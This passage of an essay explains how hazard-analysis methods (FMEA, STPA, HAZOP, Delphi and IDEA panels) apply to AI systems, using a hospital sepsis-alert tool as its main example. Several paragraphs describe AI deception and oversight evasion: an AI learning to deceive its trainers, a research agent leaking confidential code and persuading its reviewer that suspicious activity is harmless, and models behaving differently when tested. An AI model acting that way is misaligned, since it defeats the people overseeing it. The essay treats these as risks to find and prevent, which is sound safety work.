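This reasoning is weaker if the AI system changes how people work. The sepsis tool misses 100 patients a year. If nurses spot half of those patients without help, 50 go unnoticed. But nurses who take the lack of an alert as a good sign may spot only a fifth of them, and then 80 go unnoticed. The fault tree is structured correctly in both cases, but it underestimates the number of unnoticed patients in the second case if it uses the nurses' success rate from before the hospital had the tool.

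### The trouble with the risk priority number

In the table, an alert that goes to the wrong ward could lead to a patient's death, and it scores 9 × 3 × 4 = 108. An alert about someone who is already on antibiotics mostly wastes a nurse's time but scores higher, at 4 × 6 × 5 = 120, so a team working down from the highest score would deal with it first.

This happens because multiplication lets a low score on one scale offset a high score on another. A catastrophic failure that is very rare and almost impossible to notice scores 10 × 1 × 10 = 100 and ranks below both.

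The scores are also ranks, not measurements. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on proton therapy for cancer, describes them as "expert-assigned ordinal quantities". An 8 for severity is worse than a 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. The radiotherapy scales for occurrence and detection are tied to frequencies, but the scores don't rise in proportion to them. From 1 to 10, the frequency on the occurrence scale grows more than 500-fold, and the chance of missing the failure on the detection scale grows more than 2,000-fold. Even if every score is correct, a failure with twice the risk priority number doesn't carry twice the risk.

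Small disagreements can change the order. If one nurse persuades the team that alerts go to the wrong ward often enough to score 4 for occurrence, that failure rises from 108 to 144 and moves ahead of the wasted examinations. Different teams may well give the same failure different scores. Ties are also common, because the 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different numbers.

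The simplest remedy is to look at severity first. Many teams act on every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its total, which would put the misdirected alert near the top. In 2019, the joint FMEA handbook of the American and German car industries replaced the risk priority number with tables that assign each failure a high, medium or low priority and give severity the most weight. Other teams rank failures by severity and probability alone, so a failure can't rank lower just because it is easy to notice.

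Some engineers want to use data instead of experts to produce the scores. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews several attempts, including one that used 1,532 recorded failures to train models that predict the scores. This may work for a factory with years of maintenance records, but a new hospital tool has no such history, and a model trained on failures recorded at another hospital would reflect how that hospital's staff work.

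Data are even scarcer for the most serious dangers of advanced AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that learns to deceive its trainers. The paper rates the severity as catastrophic and the occurrence as "low but non-zero", and concludes that the failure deserves significant investment. Almost any conceivable catastrophe would get the same rating, so the rating doesn't help a developer prioritize. The useful part of such an FMEA is the description of causes and effects, which a domain expert can check and correct.

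### STPA on the sepsis tool

STPA is based on the idea that accidents can happen even when no part has failed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had installed anti-theft devices that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off, as every parked car does on a moving ferry. The devices worked as designed and disabled the rental cars on board. Nobody could drive the cars off, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived.

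The analysis therefore starts from what must not happen, and only later reaches the parts. The team first names the *losses*, meaning any outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable. For the sepsis tool, these could be:

- L1: a patient dies or suffers lasting injury.
- L2: a stranger reads a patient's private records.

The list of losses can include violations of fundamental rights, but somebody has to add them. A patient representative may think of some that the engineers and nurses don't. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, an STPA of a radiotherapy technique, includes damage to the department's reputation among its losses. A hospital may reasonably care about reputation, but it should keep reputational damage separate from injury to patients, because some measures protect only the reputation.

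The team then describes the states of the whole system that could lead to a loss. Leveson and Thomas call these states hazards, although they are closer to what the ISO/IEC guide calls hazardous situations. One of them might be:

- H1: a patient who is developing sepsis goes more than 30 minutes without an examination [L1].

The 30-minute limit is invented for this example, and a doctor would have to supply the real one. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a part of the system at this stage. "The tool sends no alert" would be a poor choice for H1 because it would focus everyone on the software, and a patient can go unexamined for many other reasons. The team turns H1 into a requirement by reversing it: staff must examine, within 30 minutes, every patient who is developing sepsis. It can add a second requirement for cases where they don't, for example that someone must have a way to notice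 the delay and limit the damage.

Next comes a diagram of who controls what, and what information each controller gets back. For the hospital, it might contain the following:

| Controller | What it does | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | Updates the tool | Fault reports from hospitals |
| Hospital managers | Set the alert threshold and the number of nurses | Monthly figures |
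| Tool | Sends alerts to the nurse | A click when the nurse closes the alert |
| Nurse | Examines the patient, calls the doctor | Vital signs, the patient's appearance, the doctor's reply |
| Doctor | Orders antibiotics | Test results, the nurse's reports |

An engineer could draw most of this diagram from the hospital's procedures. A nurse would correct it by adding the channels people really use, such as the message group where nurses tell one another which alerts to take seriously. The diagram also doesn't imply that anyone obeys. The tool may send an alert that the nurse doesn't act on or even see.

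The right-hand column shows some problems. The tool can detect from a click that the nurse closed the alert, but not whether she examined the patient. The nurse also gets no information about the alerts she dismissed. If one of those patients had sepsis, she might not find out, because the patient could be in intensive care by her next shift.

The team then takes each action in the diagram and asks how it could be unsafe in four ways. Two of the actions could give this table:

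| | Tool sends an alert | Nurse calls the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No alert while a patient is developing sepsis | No call after an alert for a patient who is developing sepsis |
| Given when harmful | False alarm draws the nurse away from a patient in danger | Call about a stable patient interrupts a resuscitation |
| Wrongly timed | Alert comes six hours after the patient starts to deteriorate | Nurse finishes her round before she calls |
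| Wrong duration | Alert disappears from the screen before the nurse returns | Call ends before she has given the latest blood pressure |

Leveson and Thomas say that these four categories are provably complete. A team's list can still be incomplete, because somebody has to think of each situation in which an action would be dangerous. Most false alerts are harmless, but an engineer may not realise that one could take the only nurse away from a patient who is struggling to breathe.

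They also advise teams to describe the actual situation, not what somebody believes about it. "The nurse makes no call because she thinks the alert is false" mixes the unsafe action with its cause, so the team may stop looking for other causes.

In the last step, the team describes those causes in *loss scenarios*. It takes one unsafe action, such as the missing call, and works backwards. The nurse may be unable to act because she is with another patient. She may be following a bad rule, such as calling only after two alerts in a row. A superior may have told her not to disturb the doctor at night. Or she may be wrong about the patient's condition, because information was false, late or missing, or because she disregarded correct information.

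The team also considers actions that someone takes correctly but that have no effect. For example, a doctor orders antibiotics on time, but the ward has run out and the hospital pharmacy is closed until morning. A pharmacist would think of this problem, which a software engineer would probably miss.

Beginners can get stuck at this step because the possible causes seem endless. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, to give new analysts more guidance and help reviewers look for gaps.

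### When nurses learn to ignore the alerts

The sepsis tool sends 1,350 alerts a year, of which 950 are false. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom*, a nursing article, describes how false alerts on real wards interrupt nurses over patients who clearly aren't at risk of sepsis, until the nurses tire of the alerts. Suppose that after six months the nurses follow up only half of all alerts, and can't tell the true ones from the false ones. They then act on 200 true alerts a year instead of 400. The tool still flags 80% of sepsis patients, but its alerts lead to examinations for only 40% of all sepsis patients.

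Every part of the system still works. The laboratory delivers its results on time, the alerts reach the right ward, and the tool meets its specification, which allows 950 false alarms. The nurses are also behaving reasonably, since seven out of ten alerts have wasted their time.

An FMEA team could easily miss this. Its worksheet might include a row for a nurse who closes an alert unread, but the team would probably treat that as an individual mistake, list inattention as the cause, and recommend training. To catch the problem, the team would have to connect that row with the false alarms, which aren't a failure and so may not have a row at all.

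In STPA, the team asks why the nurse would not call after a true alert. One standard answer is that she had the right information and disregarded it. The diagram shows how she learned to disregard alerts. She gets so many false alarms that she expects alerts to be wrong, and she never hears about the patients for whom a dismissed alert was right. To address this, the hospital could tell nurses what happened to the patients they were alerted about, count how many alerts lead to an examination, and raise the alert threshold if that number falls too low. A nurse could say which of these changes would make a difference.

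Leveson and Thomas describe a similar problem with a flight simulator at the University of Graz. Pilots kept breaking its pedals, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator left out the slight dip of the nose that pilots feel when an aircraft stops, so they braked longer and harder than necessary. The best solution was to change the software so that pilots got the information they needed, rather than to train the pilots or buy stronger pedals.

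Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, applied STPA to doctors' use of diagnostic AI and found 12 unsafe actions and 22 loss scenarios. In some, the doctor accepts the system's diagnosis without checking it, and in others the doctor disregards good advice. Their recommendations include showing how reliable a diagnosis is and letting doctors ask for further explanation.

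Hagiwara and colleagues listed "clinician relies too heavily on the system" as a hazard, but Leveson and Thomas would treat it as a cause. Calling it a hazard leads to the requirement that clinicians must not trust the system too much, which no designer can implement. If the hazard is instead a wrong diagnosis that nobody corrects, the team has to look for every way it could arise, including excessive trust.

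HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, is an older method from the chemical industry. *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* describes how a team divides a process into small sections and looks for deviations from the plan, using guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "other than", "early" and "late". For a blood result, the team can use "late" to find the stalled laboratory feed and "other than" to find a result from another patient. For alerts, "more" could lead the team to the tired nurses, if someone present knows what nurses do when they get too many alerts. The method can miss hazards that are part of the plan. If the specification requires the tool to recalculate scores only every six hours, the team may overlook the danger of a six-hour wait because it isn't a deviation.

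### What AI practitioners thought in 2022

AI companies came to these methods late. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022 who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, mostly as researchers, advisers and managers. The interviewer introduced FMEA with the example of a car tyre and STPA with that of a new surgical technique, then asked how each method might work on a system the interviewee had already assessed.

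The practitioners' own methods included free-form brainstorming, reading about similar products and internal lists of questions, and they had no agreed definition of the risks they were looking for. Many found it useful to go through functions, failures, effects and causes in a fixed order. They valued STPA because it starts with the people affected and what they could lose, and includes the other systems and people around a model.

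Most of the obstacles they described were inside the companies. Product teams earned recognition for launching products, so an analysis that delayed a launch worked against them. Some companies had ethical reviews that teams could skip, and the people who found a risk often had no power to make anyone fix it. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". The manager also pointed out that people with the right expertise are usually outside the team, and that finding them, explaining the project and getting their help takes time. Without that help, a company's FMEA will contain only what its engineers already know.

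Other obstacles came from the technology. A large model's abilities have no clear boundaries inside it, so they are harder to list than the functions of a bicycle. One researcher said it was hard to get people to write down a model of an entire machine-learning system. Several practitioners wondered how to analyse a system with no fixed use, such as a general language model, since the harm depends so much on who uses it and for what.

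The interviews are better evidence of the obstacles to using these methods than of how well the methods work. The practitioners had no training in safety engineering, heard about each method for around five minutes and discussed it for about ten, and none of them completed an analysis. Rismani and colleagues also point out that neither method can settle whether a system should exist. A team could use them to make gender-guessing software slightly safer, but the analysis wouldn't address the objection that no software should guess people's gender.

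### STPA on frontier AI

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Mylius noted that the leading companies' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and forecasts by experts, but no systematic method for finding hazards.

Mylius analysed a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's confidential code. Mylius could compare the results with a *safety case* that other researchers had already sketched for the agent. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

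The analysis added causes involving people and organisations as well as software. In one scenario, staff notice a leak but delay the shutdown because they are under pressure to finish important research, and the security team lacks the authority to insist. In another, the agent persuades the person who checks its work that something suspicious is harmless. It succeeds partly because it always deals with the same person and nobody else reviews the decision. In a third, a safeguard fails because of a software bug, and nobody finds out because the system never confirms that the safeguard has worked.

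These are useful additions, since a safety case that assumes a prompt shutdown depends on staff being free to order one. The comparison was an easy test for STPA, though, because the safety case was a sketch that did not try to cover everything, and Mylius chose four unsafe actions to illustrate the method. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. Still, STPA's questions led the analyst to consider managers and incentives, which a search limited to software faults would have left out.

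Later studies have looked at *loss of control*, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) recommends STPA for this because it can find risky scenarios that aren't obvious. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a requirement that safeguards always match the abilities of the model in use. If the model's abilities exceed what the safeguards can handle, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do. Meeting this requirement depends on measuring the model's abilities, which is difficult if the model behaves differently in tests.

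The method also needs some adaptation for systems that learn by trial and error, the subject of *RL-STPA* (2026). The usual steps assume the system has parts that engineers designed for a purpose. A trained network doesn't have such parts, so the analyst must find another way to divide up its behaviour.

### Too slow for AI development?

Developers who release a new model every few months may feel that they have no time for these methods, and some people who favour the methods acknowledge the problem. Mercolli and colleagues warn that a full FMEA of a complex hospital process can take a long time, especially when a committee has to agree on every score. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which tests whether AI can do part of the work, says that the effort STPA requires limits its use more than doubts about its value do.

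STPA takes less work than many people expect. Leveson and Thomas describe a team of eight that analyzed a new automated process in a factory. Only the facilitator knew STPA at the start. The whole group met twice, for less than three hours each time, and the facilitator did the rest in conversations with individual experts. The analysis took three weeks and about 300 hours of work in total, or roughly two months for one person. Leveson and Thomas say that in most projects the team spends the largest share of its time finding out how the system works.

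Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of the company's services. They found defects that, if caught earlier, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but Thomas co-wrote both the STPA handbook and the account of the trial, and the cause of an incident is easier to recognise afterwards.

In the handbook, Leveson and Thomas also make the stronger claim that people report needing 100 to 1,000 times less time for STPA than for traditional methods. They admit to having little carefully collected data, and the claim is hard to believe. If it were true of the factory, a traditional analysis would have taken between 30,000 and 300,000 hours, or up to about 150 years of work for one person.

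Mylius also replies that a team can write scenarios only for the actions that could cause the losses that matter most, though it still needs the full diagram, and that it can reuse much of the diagram for the next product. Mylius adds that someone who already works in system safety can learn the method in a few weeks, and that correcting a design early usually costs less than repairing a finished product.

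The last point is weaker for software that a company can update overnight than for an aircraft, but an update doesn't help a patient who already has kidney damage. The argument about reuse seems the best. When the software company releases a new version of the sepsis tool, the nurses, the laboratory and the pharmacy's opening hours stay the same, so the team can keep its diagram and check only the scenarios that depend on how the model behaves. This may take days instead of weeks.

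The objection is weak for the sepsis tool, because three hundred hours is a small part of the work needed to get a medical device approved, and the hospital will use the tool for years. The objection is stronger for a developer whose general-purpose model has millions of users, because that developer can't list everyone who might be harmed or draw a diagram of every workplace. But a hospital that uses the model to write shift summaries knows its staff, its patients and what they could lose, so it can do that part of the analysis.

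## Choosing the experts and collecting their judgements

Even a team that follows FMEA or STPA exactly can miss hazards that none of its members know about. The developer therefore needs people who know different things, and a way to collect what they know before the most senior person persuades the others.

### Whose knowledge the team needs

For the sepsis tool, five kinds of people would each probably see a hazard that the others miss.

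| Who | What they know | A hazard they would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious-disease doctor | How the illness behaves | Beta blockers, a common heart medicine, slow the pulse, so a tool that looks for a fast pulse scores these patients too low |
| Night nurse | How staff really do the work | Nurses on the night shift share one login, so an alert that one of them closes vanishes from all their screens |
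| Expert on rights and law | What other people may do with the records | A false alarm stays in a patient's file, and a life insurer later reads it as a history of serious illness |
| Engineer | How the software handles data | When a blood result is missing, the program fills in an average value, so a patient nobody has tested looks healthy |
| Sepsis survivor or relative | What happens to patients and families | Staff dismiss a wife's warning that her husband seems confused, because the tool has sent no alert |

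The hospital's rules forbid shared logins, so anyone who knows the ward only from its written procedures would assume nobody shares one. The nurse can't tell that the blood result was filled in, because the score on her screen looks like any other.

Some people fit more than one row, such as a nurse who has had sepsis. Others fit none despite having the right job title. For example, a director of nursing who last worked a night shift fifteen years ago may never have seen the alert screen. Asking candidates what they have done recently, such as how many of these alerts they handled last month, is better than relying on job titles.

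### Why reputation is a poor guide

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested 123 experts in medicine, ecology and related fields at six workshops. The participants rated themselves and one another for expertise, then answered five to ten factual questions from their own field. They largely agreed about who the top experts were, even in workshops where most of them had just met and each had spoken for about a minute. But the ratings had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in any workshop.

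The workshops were small, so they could have missed a weak relationship between experts' ratings and their accuracy. After participants discussed the questions, the higher-rated experts were more accurate in five of the six workshops, though sometimes only slightly. The correlation averaged about 0.2, which is too weak to identify the most accurate expert in a workshop.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, similarly found that titles, years of experience and self-ratings did not predict how accurately 76 people judged future conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The most accurate participants were not among those whom colleagues had recommended.

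However, in *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, people with a relevant formal qualification were right 85% of the time. Qualification and confidence in one's own diagnosis predicted accuracy, but years of work did not. Training probably matters more when the task is a diagnosis it covers.

All three studies tested people on questions with known answers, which is a different task from thinking of a hazard that nobody has mentioned. Nearly all the participants also had some relevant background, so the results don't show that people without it would be suitable. They suggest choosing people for what they can add to the group and checking their estimates where possible. Before asking nurses how often alerts go to the wrong ward, the team could ask how many patients moved at night last month and compare the answers with the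 hospital's records.

### Diversity as a claim about errors

People with the same training tend to overlook the same hazards, so a group with mixed training can find more hazards even if each member finds fewer. Suppose three doctors each list ten hazards, of which eight are on all three lists and two are unique to each doctor. Together they have found 14. A doctor, a nurse and an engineer might each list only eight, but if two are on all three lists and the other six are unique to each person, together they have found 20.

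The same applies to estimates of a number, such as how often nurses dismiss a true alert. Suppose the error in each expert's estimate has variance σ², a measure of how large the errors typically are, and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. If the team averages *n* estimates, the variance of the error in the average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

With unrelated errors (ρ = 0), two experts halve the variance. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts only reduce it to 55% of σ², and adding more can't bring it below 50%. So two experts who make different mistakes can be more useful than ten who make similar ones. Experts who differ in age, sex and nationality may still miss the same hazards if they all trained in the same field.

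AI developers and AI researchers seem to neglect some of the same risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,863 distinct risks that developers had described in the documentation of models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and compared them with 967 risks from research papers and 869 recorded incidents. Developers mostly wrote about technical limits, safety problems and bias. Researchers put more weight on governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together accounted for fewer than 15% of the incidents. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents, but both groups paid them too little attention.

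The incidents came largely from news reports, which cover some harms more than others, so the exact shares are unreliable. Still, if a welfare office consulted both a developer and an AI researcher about its benefits tool, they might say little about fraud, whereas an investigator with years of experience in identity theft would probably raise it first.

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend a panel of five to 20 people with varied knowledge, although they found little direct evidence about the best number. A panel of 12 for the sepsis tool could include three nurses from different wards and shifts, two doctors, two engineers, two patient representatives, a pharmacist, the laboratory manager and an expert on patients' rights.

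A second panel adds less than the first. In *Eliciting patient-important outcomes through group brainstorming*, three separate groups named 38 distinct outcomes that mattered to patients. The first group named 33, the second added three and the third added two. A hospital with money for two panels might do better to recruit the second from people unlike those in the first.

### A sound procedure

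Once the developer has its panel, a facilitator who didn't build the tool can take it through six steps:

1. Brief the experts on what the tool reads, what it does, who gets the alerts, and how it did in tests. Leave out the company's own list of hazards and its estimates of risk. People tend to *anchor* on the first figure or idea they see, which means that their own answers stay too close to it.
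2. Have each expert list hazards alone, in writing.
3. Pool the lists without names and merge the duplicates. Keep the strange entries, since a hazard that only one person listed may be one that only that person could know about.
4. Have each expert rate every hazard alone.
5. Show everyone the spread of ratings and discuss the large differences.
6. Have each expert rate the hazards again, alone, with a sentence of explanation.

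The second step is the easiest to skip because a meeting feels more productive. In *The Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich tested this step by asking 44 university students, in groups of four, to think of new products. In one condition, each group worked together for 30 minutes, while in the other, students worked alone for 10 minutes before meeting as a group for 20. Working alone first produced about three times as many ideas, and judges rated them slightly higher on average.

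Girotra and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Only one person can speak at a time, people hold back ideas that others might criticise, and some people leave the work to others. On a ward, the second reason is probably the strongest. A junior nurse may not want to say in front of her manager that everyone shares a login, but she might write it on an unsigned sheet. The experiment involved students and consumer products, so it doesn't show that working alone would triple the number of hazards found.

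Even when sheets are unsigned, a panel with only one night worker will know who wrote about the night shift. The facilitator can reduce this problem by recruiting several night nurses, or by collecting each person's list separately and rewording the entries.

### Nominal groups, Delphi and IDEA

Three established methods use versions of these steps. In the *nominal group technique*, people write down their ideas in silence, share them in turn, discuss them, and then make their final judgements privately. Collecting ideas this way prevents the first or loudest speaker from setting the agenda, but a consultant can still talk a nurse out of her view during the discussion.

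In the *Delphi* method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and without meeting, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again, usually for two or three rounds. In the original version, the first round asks an open question, so the experts help to decide what the later rounds will cover. Anonymity guards against deference to rank and lets people change their minds without embarrassment. Nurses who work nights can also take part without attending a daytime meeting.

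Rowe and Wright counted five studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary meetings and one in which they were less accurate. Delphi groups were also more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two. The remaining comparisons were ties. Many of these studies used a simplified version of the method, with students instead of experts. Comparisons between Delphi and the nominal group technique had mixed results, so convenience is a reasonable basis for choosing between them.

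Delphi can still produce a false consensus. If the experts see only the group's average, some will move towards it merely because it is the average. In an earlier experiment by Rowe and Wright, accuracy improved most when participants saw other people's reasons. These participants changed their answers less often, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. Rowe and Wright therefore advise giving the panel everyone's reasons along with the average, and warn against adding rounds to force agreement.

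In one study, staff of a computing company and naval personnel each answered questions from inside and outside their own field. Over successive rounds, their accuracy rose on questions from their own field and fell on the others. An engineer should therefore be free to skip a question about how nurses behave.

The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a method for estimating numbers. Each expert studies the question and gives a private estimate, the group discusses the results, each expert gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these final answers. According to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, the protocol includes ways to reduce anchoring, dominance and overconfidence, and does not require consensus. For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest realistic values, their best guess, and how confident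 they are that the true value lies in that range.

For the sepsis tool, the team could ask the panel what share of patients with sepsis the nurses would spot if an alert failed to arrive, and request a range instead of a single guess to show the uncertainty. The earlier risk calculation assumed half, which gave one lasting injury a year from late blood results. If the panel's range is 30% to 70%, the estimate runs from 1.4 injuries a year down to 0.6.

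Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA in their reef study. They divided the participants into eight groups, and 58 people completed both rounds of 14 questions. After the discussion, 44 changed at least one best guess, and 36 of those 44 became more accurate overall. Six of the eight group averages were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. The gains after discussion were modest, and some may have come from taking a second look, since the study had no comparison group that revised its answers without discussion.

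Experts were still overconfident when they answered the four questions. In the first round, ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time typically did so only 69% of the time. The team should therefore treat the panel's range for the nurses as somewhat too narrow.

For the sepsis tool, a nominal group could list the hazards in one afternoon, and the team could then use IDEA to estimate the few numbers that affect the result most. Nearly all the evidence for these methods concerns the accuracy of estimates, so it is of little help in predicting how many hazards a panel will find.

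### Recording disagreement

Suppose five people rate the severity of three hazards from 1 to 10:

| Hazard | Doctor | Nurse | Engineer | Rights expert | Patient representative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program fills in a missing blood result | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| One nurse closes an alert for everybody | 8 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Insurer misreads a false alarm | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 6 |

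If the team records only the averages, the three hazards look the same. The medians, or middle ratings, are 6, 8 and 4, but ranking by them would put the insurer hazard last, and the team still wouldn't know why two people rated it 9.

The experts' reasons show that they disagreed about a fact, namely how soon another nurse would notice the patient. The engineer and the rights expert assumed it would happen within minutes, but the nurse knows that at night it could take hours. Once she explains this, they may well raise their ratings. If they don't, the team can check how long it takes from the hospital's records.

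The experts all agree that an insurer could refuse the patient life insurance, but they disagree about how bad that is compared with a physical injury. More data won't settle this, so the team should record both views, with the role of each person who held them, and pass them to whoever decides whether to release the tool.

Experts' ratings can differ because the question is flawed. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks. One was the risk to the welfare of AI systems, but the severity scale had no category for harm to an AI system. Several experts explained in written comments that their ratings reflected confusion about the framing, not a judgement of the risk's importance. Without these comments, the ratings would have looked like a real difference of opinion. The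 paper's main severity chart omits this risk.

A large panel can also make an average look more certain than it is. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of dangerous AI capabilities causing a catastrophe within five years at 21.5% on average, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%, if companies and governments carried on as usual. The interval describes only the uncertainty about the panel's average. Individual estimates may have varied far more, and all the experts could be wrong in the same direction.

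If even one expert rates a hazard 8 or higher and gives a reason, the hospital could keep it on the list until somebody has checked the reason. This makes the list longer, but the other experts can't outvote the only one who knows about a danger.

### Consultation that cannot change the design

Many companies that consult outsiders do it too late for the answers to matter much. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. The survey asked whom they had involved in one particular system:

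- 58% had involved its users.
- 23% had involved domain experts.
- 11% had involved affected people who don't use the system, although 32% said it affected such people.
- 4% had involved the general public, although 28% said the system affected it.

The most common methods were prototype and usability tests, which took place when the system's purpose and main features were already fixed. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives with the people who would use it or be affected by it. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Most survey participants came from a paid research platform, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the industry.

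Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies and found that, since 2023, more developers have involved users in testing and a growing number of studies describe work with outside experts such as clinicians. But developers still mostly involve users late and through intermediaries. Few of the studies covered generative AI, so practice at the leading AI companies may differ.

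At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Tawanna Dillahunt of the University of Michigan argued for sharing decisions with communities from the start, which she said makes developers much more likely to anticipate harms. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described a case in which members of the public proposed and debated rules for how a model should behave, and the company trained a model on the resulting rules. That model seemed less biased, though Ganguli said that outside confirmation would be valuable.

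Consulting experts at the right time isn't enough if nobody has to act on their answers. The developer can name one person with the authority to delay the release, and have that person reply in writing to each concern, stating what will change or why nothing will. Some researchers propose review boards for this purpose, modelled on the ethics boards that approve medical research. Deng and colleagues found that such boards are rare and often lack clear authority or money.

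Consulting experts late still has some use. A nurse who first sees the finished tool can't change its purpose, but she can report the shared login, and the company can fix that in a week.

### Unpaid and hand-picked participants

Consultation takes up participants' time. At the National Academies workshop, Gloria Washington of Howard University said that developers often bring communities in only after a technology has harmed them, and that community members too often bear the costs in time and money. When the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy gathered views for its Blueprint, panellists on criminal justice called for advisory boards and paid community input before anyone builds the technology.

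Developers reply that good experts are expensive and busy. Deng and colleagues report cases in which attempts to involve experts failed because the budget was too small or the timetables didn't match. For the sepsis tool, twelve people working eight hours each at $100 an hour would cost $9,600, which is hardly prohibitive. Scheduling is harder, since a ward can't spare three nurses on the same day. The company could pay the hospital for replacement staff and hold several short sessions.

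Payment may make participants reluctant to criticise the company. It helps if the company fixes the fee in advance, pays it regardless of what participants find, and lets somebody else choose them. For example, nurses could elect their own representatives, or their union could name them. At the same workshop, Thomas Kochan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described how Kaiser Permanente, an American health care company, let its staff and their unions help design new facilities and the technology in them.

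Panels that organisers pick themselves are common even among researchers who study trustworthy AI. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) reports a workshop of 29 researchers whom the organisers invited through their professional networks, without an open call. No patients took part, participants knew who had written what, and the organisers contributed to the results. The organisers chose a workshop over Delphi because they wanted to create new ideas instead of collecting existing opinions. That is a fair reason for meeting in person, but it does not justify leaving out patients.

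Bürger and colleagues deserve credit for publishing all this, because readers can judge whose views are missing. A developer could do the same, and could also use a technique from Hemming and colleagues, who asked participants to nominate three recognised experts and three people who might have some insight but whom others would not call experts.

### Secrecy before launch

Companies don't want competitors to see an unfinished product, and hospitals must protect patients' records. Every healthcare study in Deng and colleagues' review reported that privacy and compliance rules made it hard for developers to share internal data with clinicians. Company leaders were also reluctant to show experimental features to outside users without clear procedures for managing the risks.

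Much of this is avoidable when the task is to find hazards. The panel needs to know what data the tool reads, what it does and who receives its alerts. It doesn't need the source code, and the examples can use invented patients. Participants can sign a confidentiality agreement that covers the rest until launch.

However, the agreement should not cover dangers to patients. If a nurse learns that the tool scores people on beta blockers too low, and the company releases it anyway, she must be free to tell her hospital. The company can also publish the concerns and its replies at launch, when it no longer needs to keep the tool secret from competitors.

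### Experts who speak for other people

A doctor may tell the panel that patients won't mind if the company keeps their records to improve the tool. The doctor knows a great deal about patients' illnesses but is only guessing about what they would accept. Saeri and colleagues' panel of AI experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to the risks it rated. The panel may be right, but its judgement is weak evidence of which harms the public would most want to prevent.

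The facilitator can ask each person to mark every entry as something they have seen or something they believe about others. The doctor's comment about privacy would be marked as a belief about others, and the team would then ask patients. This takes little effort and also protects the experts, who are often asked questions outside their field.

Representatives of patients have a similar limitation. A charity for sepsis survivors can describe what its members went through, but those members don't include patients who died, and probably include few whose dementia would have kept them from telling a nurse that they felt worse. Bereaved relatives and carers could fill some of that gap. When a group has no suitable representative, the team should record that nobody spoke for it, so that the person who decides on release doesn't mistake a lack of objections for agreement.

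## How many hazards expert analysis finds and misses

Experts who know the ward and follow a sound procedure will still miss hazards. One way to find out how many is to have two teams analyse the same process, then compare their lists of hazards. Shebl (2010) did this at two teaching hospitals in the same English health trust, in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*.

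The teams used FMEA to study how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two intravenous antibiotics that can damage the kidneys. This work involved no AI, but it resembles the work around the sepsis tool in that staff take blood, the laboratory reports a result, and somebody has to act on it. Each team had seven members, including a senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, and met four times for 90 minutes. Team A also had a laboratory manager, while Team B had four pharmacists.

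Each team listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists, so each team missed about two-thirds of what the other found. The teams had described the process in much the same way, so their results diverged mostly when they identified what could go wrong. Differences in team membership probably explain some of this. Team A treated laboratory analysis as a separate step, and Team B included two separate reviews by a pharmacist.

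The teams also disagreed about which failures mattered most, as their risk priority numbers show:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
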